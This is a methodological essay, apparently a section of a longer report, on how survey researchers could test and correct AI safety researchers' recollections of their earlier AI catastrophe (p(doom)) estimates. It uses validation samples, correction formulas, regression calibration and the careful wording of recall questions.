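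Forty-nine people are too few to measure a modest change in average opinion, but they could be enough to learn a good deal about memory. If they had recalled their earlier risk estimates, and if the changes in those estimates had a standard deviation of 15 points and random memory errors had one of 10 points, we could estimate the weight of the present to within about 0.2 either way, which is enough to tell 0.75 from 0.3. The actual risk answers would have been less useful. Both surveys asked for the probability that the long-run effect of such machines would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", but the median answer in 2019 was only 2%, so most people's answers probably hadn't moved far enough to tell a memory of the old figure from a repetition of the new one.

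The Harvard event in March 2026 came just as close to testing recall. Kestin and Soares asked the audience the same four questions before and after the talk, plus one about how much people had already heard on the subject, but didn't ask which answers people had chosen the first time. Of the 89 who answered both polls, 54 gave the same probability twice. Asking them to recall their first answer would have shown whether people who have just heard a persuasive talk imagine that it changed their estimate. Asking the other 35 would have shown how far people's memory of an old estimate shifts toward their new one. Because only an hour had passed, accurate answers would have been weak evidence about memory after six years, while errors would have been striking. Nobody can ask these people now, because the poll collected no identifying information.

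The added question raises a problem of recall, since people were asked only after the talk how much they had heard about the subject before it. Someone whose estimate had just jumped may have concluded that the subject was new to her, while someone who hadn't changed his estimate may have overstated how much he already knew. This could explain part of the finding that newcomers changed most. The effect is probably small, since most people know whether they have read a book about AI risk, but asking the question before the talk would have ruled it out.

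### Panels that can still ask

The best opportunity to test recall now is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose catastrophe forecasts and changing views of AI's impact appeared at the start of this report. Its 339 experts have answered monthly surveys since June 2025 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Questioning the same people repeatedly would make such tests easy, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that it may also help to separate real changes of mind from noise.

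Of the 264 people who told the Forecasting Research Institute twice how large they expect AI's impact to be, 26% (nearly 70 people) changed their answer by more than one level on the scale, so they have a sizable change to remember or forget. The panel gave its estimates of AI catastrophe in May and June 2026. If the organizers repeat that question in 2027 and also ask panelists to recall their earlier answers, they will have original, current and recalled estimates of something close to p(doom).

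The organizers could also check whether panelists remember their reasons. In the first three surveys, Murphy and colleagues collected over 460,000 words in which experts explained their forecasts. A panelist who recalls the wrong number may still remember correctly that she was worried about cyberattacks, or may replace that worry with whatever worries her now. But most of these experts are not AI safety researchers, and they make so many forecasts that they could easily confuse them. The organizers would also have to make sure nobody looked up their old answers.

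The AI Impacts surveys may include estimates that people gave before they went to work in AI safety. The group asked AI researchers almost identical questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and received 2,778 responses in 2023. It presents these as repeated surveys of a field, not as a panel that follows individuals. It could test these people's recall only if it can link their names to their answers. It would also have to repeat the exact question each person saw, because it randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions of its main question about extinction. A simpler test would use the question about the probability of extremely bad outcomes, which everyone answered.

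Researchers in other fields have shown that such tests are practical. Jaspers, Lubbers and De Graaf (2009), in *Measuring Once Twice*, compared people's attitudes to euthanasia, homosexuality and migrants in 1995 with their recollections of those attitudes in 2006. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023), in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, asked members of a German panel to recall their answers to an earlier survey and found evidence that some could.

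### Checking memories against records

A study of AI safety researchers would need a validation sample, a subgroup with both a recalled estimate and a dated record of the original. The records could come from job applications, emails, forum posts or old surveys, and each kind is biased in its own way. An applicant to an AI safety fellowship has a reason to sound worried, while someone writing to a skeptical parent may downplay the worry. Answers to confidential surveys are probably the most candid, but they are usable only if someone can still connect them to names.

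The recorded and recalled estimates must be answers to the same question. A blog post from 2023 might give 35% as the author's own conclusion and 5% as the figure after allowing for what good forecasters believe. An author who now recalls 35% would be right about the first number and badly wrong about the second. The wording of the question also matters. Zhang and colleagues found that AI timelines were 57% shorter among people who named the year for a given probability than among people who gave the probability for a given year. If the record used one form and the recall question used the other, even people with perfect memories would seem to misremember.

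Researchers should ask people to recall their estimates before anyone looks for the records. If they invite someone because of her blog post from 2021, she will probably reread it, and her answer won't test her memory. They could instead question everyone in the field, then ask at the end for permission to search for records. Some people will refuse, perhaps including those whose recall is least accurate, as with the Kenyan parents who gave up money to avoid seeing their old answers. Whoever extracts estimates from the records shouldn't know what the person recalled, because someone who expects 25% may read that number into a vague email.

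Participants should also give their current estimate before they see the record of their earlier one, because seeing an old belief may change the present one. Wolfe's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 2024 paper titled *Verification of past beliefs influences current beliefs*. Suppose a researcher would say 30% today. If she first learns that she said 10% in 2020, she may decide that she has become too alarmed and say 25% instead. The study would then underestimate how much her estimate had changed.

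With all three numbers, researchers can measure the constant shift (*a*) and the weight of the present (*w*). It's best to start with people whose estimates haven't changed, because the weight of the present can't affect what they recall. For example, 20 people who said 20% when they joined and still say 20% might recall 17% on average, which makes *a* equal to −3 points. Another 40 people might have gone from 10% to 30% and recall 21%. Adding back the 3 points gives 24%, which is 14 points above their original estimate. Their estimates rose by 20 points, so *w* is 14/20, or 0.7.

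A real study would fit one equation to everyone's data, predicting the recalled estimate from the original and current ones. It should let the two weights vary freely instead of forcing them to add up to 1, since the Malawian farmers' weights added up to nowhere near 1. It should also allow for records that people made on an unusually good or bad day. Two records from the same person in the same month would show how much estimates vary. To check that the equation doesn't fit merely by chance, researchers could estimate *a* and *w* from half of the sample and test how well they predict the other half's recalled estimates.

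### Undoing the error

Once researchers know *a* and w, they can rearrange the recall equation to estimate what people without records originally thought:

P = (R − a − wC) / (1 − w)

For the invented researcher who recalls 25% and now says 30%, with no constant shift and a weight of 0.75, this gives (25 − 22.5) / 0.25, or 10%, which was her original estimate. The result is exact only because her recalled estimate contained no random error. If she had mistakenly recalled 30%, the formula would give 30%, and if she had recalled 20%, it would give −10%. Dividing by 0.25 multiplies every random error by four, so a 5-point error in recall becomes a 20-point error in the corrected estimate.

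The result also depends heavily on w. The table keeps her answers the same and changes only the weight:

| Weight of the present (w) | Corrected original estimate | What a 5-point slip becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 23% | 7 points |
| 0.50 | 20% | 10 points |
| 0.65 | 16% | 14 points |
| 0.75 | 10% | 20 points |
| 0.80 | 5% | 25 points |

With a weight of 1, the formula would divide by zero. In a sense this is correct, because someone who only repeats her current view has revealed nothing about her old one.

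Averaging over many people reduces random error, but it doesn't remove the error from a wrong value of w or *a*. If a hundred researchers each have a random error of about 20 points after correction, their average will typically be off by only two points. If they have all become more worried, though, a wrong w distorts all their estimates in the same direction. Suppose a field recalls 25% on average and now says 30%. The table applies to the whole field, so its true starting average could be 16% if w is 0.65, or 5% if w is 0.80. Errors in the shift, *a*, are also magnified. When w is 0.75, a three-point error in *a* moves the corrected average by 12 points.

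### A steadier correction

Regression calibration, a standard statistical method for imperfect measurements, avoids the division. In principle, when someone has no record of their original estimate, researchers could find people in the validation sample who gave the same recalled and current estimates, and use the average of what those people originally said. Few people will match exactly, so researchers instead use the validation sample to fit a line that predicts the original estimate from the recalled and current ones.

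For example, take people who now say 30%, and assume that their recorded original estimates average 15% with a standard deviation of 10 points. Their memories have a weight of 0.75, no constant shift, and random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The two methods then give very different results for someone without a record:

| Recalled estimate | Formula | Regression calibration |
|---|---|---|
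| 20% | −10% | 10% |
| 25% | 10% | 14% |
| 30% | 30% | 18% |

A 5-point slip now moves the result by only 4 points. Calibration gives little weight to a recalled estimate that is mostly noise and relies more on what is typical of people with records, so it is a poor way to reconstruct an unusual person's history. Someone who joined at 40%, fell to 30% and recalled 32.5%, just as the equation predicts, would get a calibrated estimate of only 20%. Calibration suits questions about a field's average, but its results vary much less than recruits' real starting points did.

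The formula works for people without records as long as their memories err in the same way as those of the validation sample. Calibration also requires that the two groups started with similar estimates. If people without records had joined at 5% on average and now say 30%, calibration would put their average starting point at 13%, because it pulls them toward the validation sample's average starting estimate of 15%.

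People who leave records probably differ from those who don't. Someone who published a p(doom) in 2020 may have had stronger views than other newcomers, or more practice at forecasting. They may also remember the number better because they wrote it down and defended it, in which case a weight estimated from them will be too low for everyone else. Adjusting for education or interest in the subject may not help. Democratic Audit's *The use of voter recall in election studies is unreliable* (2014) reports on a panel of voters whose recollections put the share who had switched party 14 percentage points too low. Personal characteristics and attitudes didn't explain who remembered correctly.

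The best validation sample would be a whole group in which everyone had to give an estimate, such as all the applicants to a fellowship who had to give one on the application form. Without such a group, researchers could compare the current and recalled estimates of people who have records of their original estimates with those of people who don't. If the two groups differ on these, there is little reason to think that their original estimates were similar.

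### Taking people back to the time

Correction magnifies random error, so it would be better to start with less of it. Interviewers often date past events with a life-event calendar, on which people first mark things they can place easily, such as moves, jobs and births. An AI safety researcher could mark when he finished his degree, first read about AI risk and took his first contract. This should help the mathematician who remembers his old estimate but attaches it to the wrong year.

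It is less clear whether it would improve the estimate itself. *Reconstructing Experiences through Sketching* (Karapanos, Martens and Hassenzahl, 2009) describes a related method in which people divide the previous day into episodes before they say how they felt in each. The results come close to what people report at the time. But a day is much easier to reconstruct than a year, and feelings are tied to particular episodes in a way that probabilities aren't. Even when the German participants were shown a graph of COVID-19 cases from the time, their recalled ratings were still tied mainly to their current views.

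Karapanos and colleagues also tested whether drawing helps. They asked 48 students to report experiences with mobile phones they had owned for four to 18 months. For one quality of the phone, the students used a tool to sketch how their opinion had changed since they bought it, and attached experiences to each rise or fall. For another, they only reported experiences. They reported an average of 5.3 experiences when they sketched and 4.0 when they didn't, and sketching also made their accounts more consistent a week later.

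Karapanos and colleagues could not check whether the sketches were accurate, because they had no earlier opinions to compare them with. They argued that accuracy hardly matters for products, since people act on what they remember and pass it on to others. But accuracy is essential in a study of p(doom), and consistent sketches don't establish it, because someone can draw the same wrong line twice. It is encouraging that three quarters of the experiences came from the first month of ownership, so people may find the beginning of something easier to remember than the middle.

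The order of drawing seems to matter. One version of the tool had people sketch the overall trend first and then explain it, while another had them start at the day of purchase and work forward, adding experiences as they went. People reported more experiences with the second version. In a smaller earlier study, one participant complained about starting with the trend: "I would disregard things that didn't go where I wanted to go." A researcher who first draws a steady climb from 5% to 30% may leave out the month in 2022 when she thought the danger had passed. She would do better to start with her earliest estimate and work forward, without deciding the overall trend in advance.

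Another approach is to ask people for their old reasons before asking for their old estimates. Survey researchers had hardly studied how to help people recall attitudes before van der Vaart's *Testing a Cue-list to Aid Attitude Recall in Surveys*, which reports the first test of a standard list of prompts. The test asked about attitudes to unemployment, using advantages and disadvantages of being unemployed as prompts. A list for AI safety could contain arguments for and against worrying that people were discussing in the year someone joined the field. It would have to leave out later events, which would remind people of what they know now.

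The evidence on whether thinking about reasons helps is mixed. Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer reduced hindsight bias by helping people recall what they had known when they first answered. But Wolfe lists a 2024 talk called *Elaboration of beliefs does not influence belief change or awareness of it*. The two results don't directly conflict, because spelling out a belief is different from retrieving one's earlier reasons for it. Still, the second suggests that thinking a belief through does little to help people notice when they change their minds.

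### The wording of the question

A recall question shouldn't require a number from people who never had one. It could offer three answers: "I had a number and remember it", "I had a number but don't remember it", and "I had no number". People who choose the second or third could give a range for what they would probably have said.

These answers could also help researchers separate people who remember from people who repeat their current view. If the people who say they remember their number have a weight of 0.2 in the validation sample, and the rest have a weight of 0.9, researchers can accept the first group's estimates with little correction. If both groups have the same weight, feeling that you remember a number doesn't make your recall more likely to be accurate.

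Asking only whether someone has become more or less worried can be misleading, even though the people working from home judged the direction of their own changes fairly reliably. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, found that when surveys ask how an event or a piece of information changed people's attitudes, people often report the attitude they have instead of the change. Someone very worried about AI may say that a new model made her "more worried" because that is the answer nearest to "worried". As a result, these questions often get even the direction of an effect wrong. The paper's later *Errata* corrects a few details but does not change this conclusion.

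Graham and Coppock randomly assigned some people to state their current opinion before being asked how it had changed, and these people exaggerated the change substantially less. Perhaps people who have already said how worried they are no longer need to use the question about change to say it again. The order may not matter when a question asks for the old belief itself, since Wolfe and Williams reversed it and found no effect. A survey that asks both kinds of question should therefore begin with the current estimate.

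Graham and Coppock's alternative is to ask what people would think if they had never received the information. In AI safety, the question could be "What would your estimate be today if you had never worked in this field?" The answer shouldn't be used in place of an original estimate. A researcher who went from 10% to 30% might say 22%, meaning she thinks the news alone would have raised her estimate by 12 points and her work added another eight. Those eight points are closer than the full 20 to what an outsider wants to know about the field's arguments. They are also harder to check, because no record can exist of what she would have thought in a different career. Researchers could compare such answers only with the estimates of similar people who never joined the field.

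People could also try "considering the opposite", which means listing reasons why their earlier estimate might have been quite different from the one they recalled, then answering again. This is a familiar remedy for hindsight bias, where the error has a known direction, but it could make recalled p(doom) estimates less accurate. A researcher who has always said 30% and correctly remembers it may talk herself into a lower number, and the survey will record a change of mind that never happened. Researchers should test the technique on people whose records show no change before using it on a whole field.

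The same validation sample could test most of these methods. Researchers could randomly give people a calendar, a list of old arguments or a plain question, then compare how far each group's answers are from the records. They should look separately at people whose estimates changed and people whose estimates didn't, since a method that makes everyone report more change will help those whose estimates changed and mislead the rest.

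### An estimate recorded on entry

The field can avoid most of this work for people who haven't joined yet by recording their estimates when they arrive. The best time is probably after they have accepted a job or fellowship, when they no longer need to impress a selection committee, but before their first day, when colleagues begin to influence them. The form should define the event exactly and ask about extinction separately from a permanent loss of human control. It should accept a range or "I have no number", and ask for a sentence or two of reasons.

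One early answer may not be enough. In *A Valid Self-Report is Never Late, Nor is it Early*, Dudzik and Broekens (2023) argue that people can report an emotion too soon as well as too late, because they may still be working out how they feel. They recommend recording how much time has passed and, for complicated events, combining a prompt report with a later one. Newcomers seem to be making up their minds about AI risk too, as those at Harvard did in a single evening, though an estimate isn't an emotion. Asking again a week after the first answer would show how much a newcomer's estimate varies by itself. Asking a third time after three months would show where it settled, though by then some of the change would come from the job.

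Writing down a number can also affect later answers. Rettig and Struminskaya point out that people who remember their answers to an earlier survey can distort the results of a repeated one. A researcher who remembers writing 10% may write it again to be consistent, or change it to show that she has learned something. To test for this, organizations could ask all but a random fifth of their recruits for an estimate, then ask everyone a few years later and compare the two groups. If the averages are about the same, recording the first estimate probably had little effect on later ones.

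Someone other than the employer should keep the answers, along with a contact address that will still work if the respondent leaves the field. Later surveys should ask respondents to recall their estimate before showing them the original. People who joined the field years ago can't recover their first estimate this way, but they can record their current one, which they may be trying to remember in 2030.
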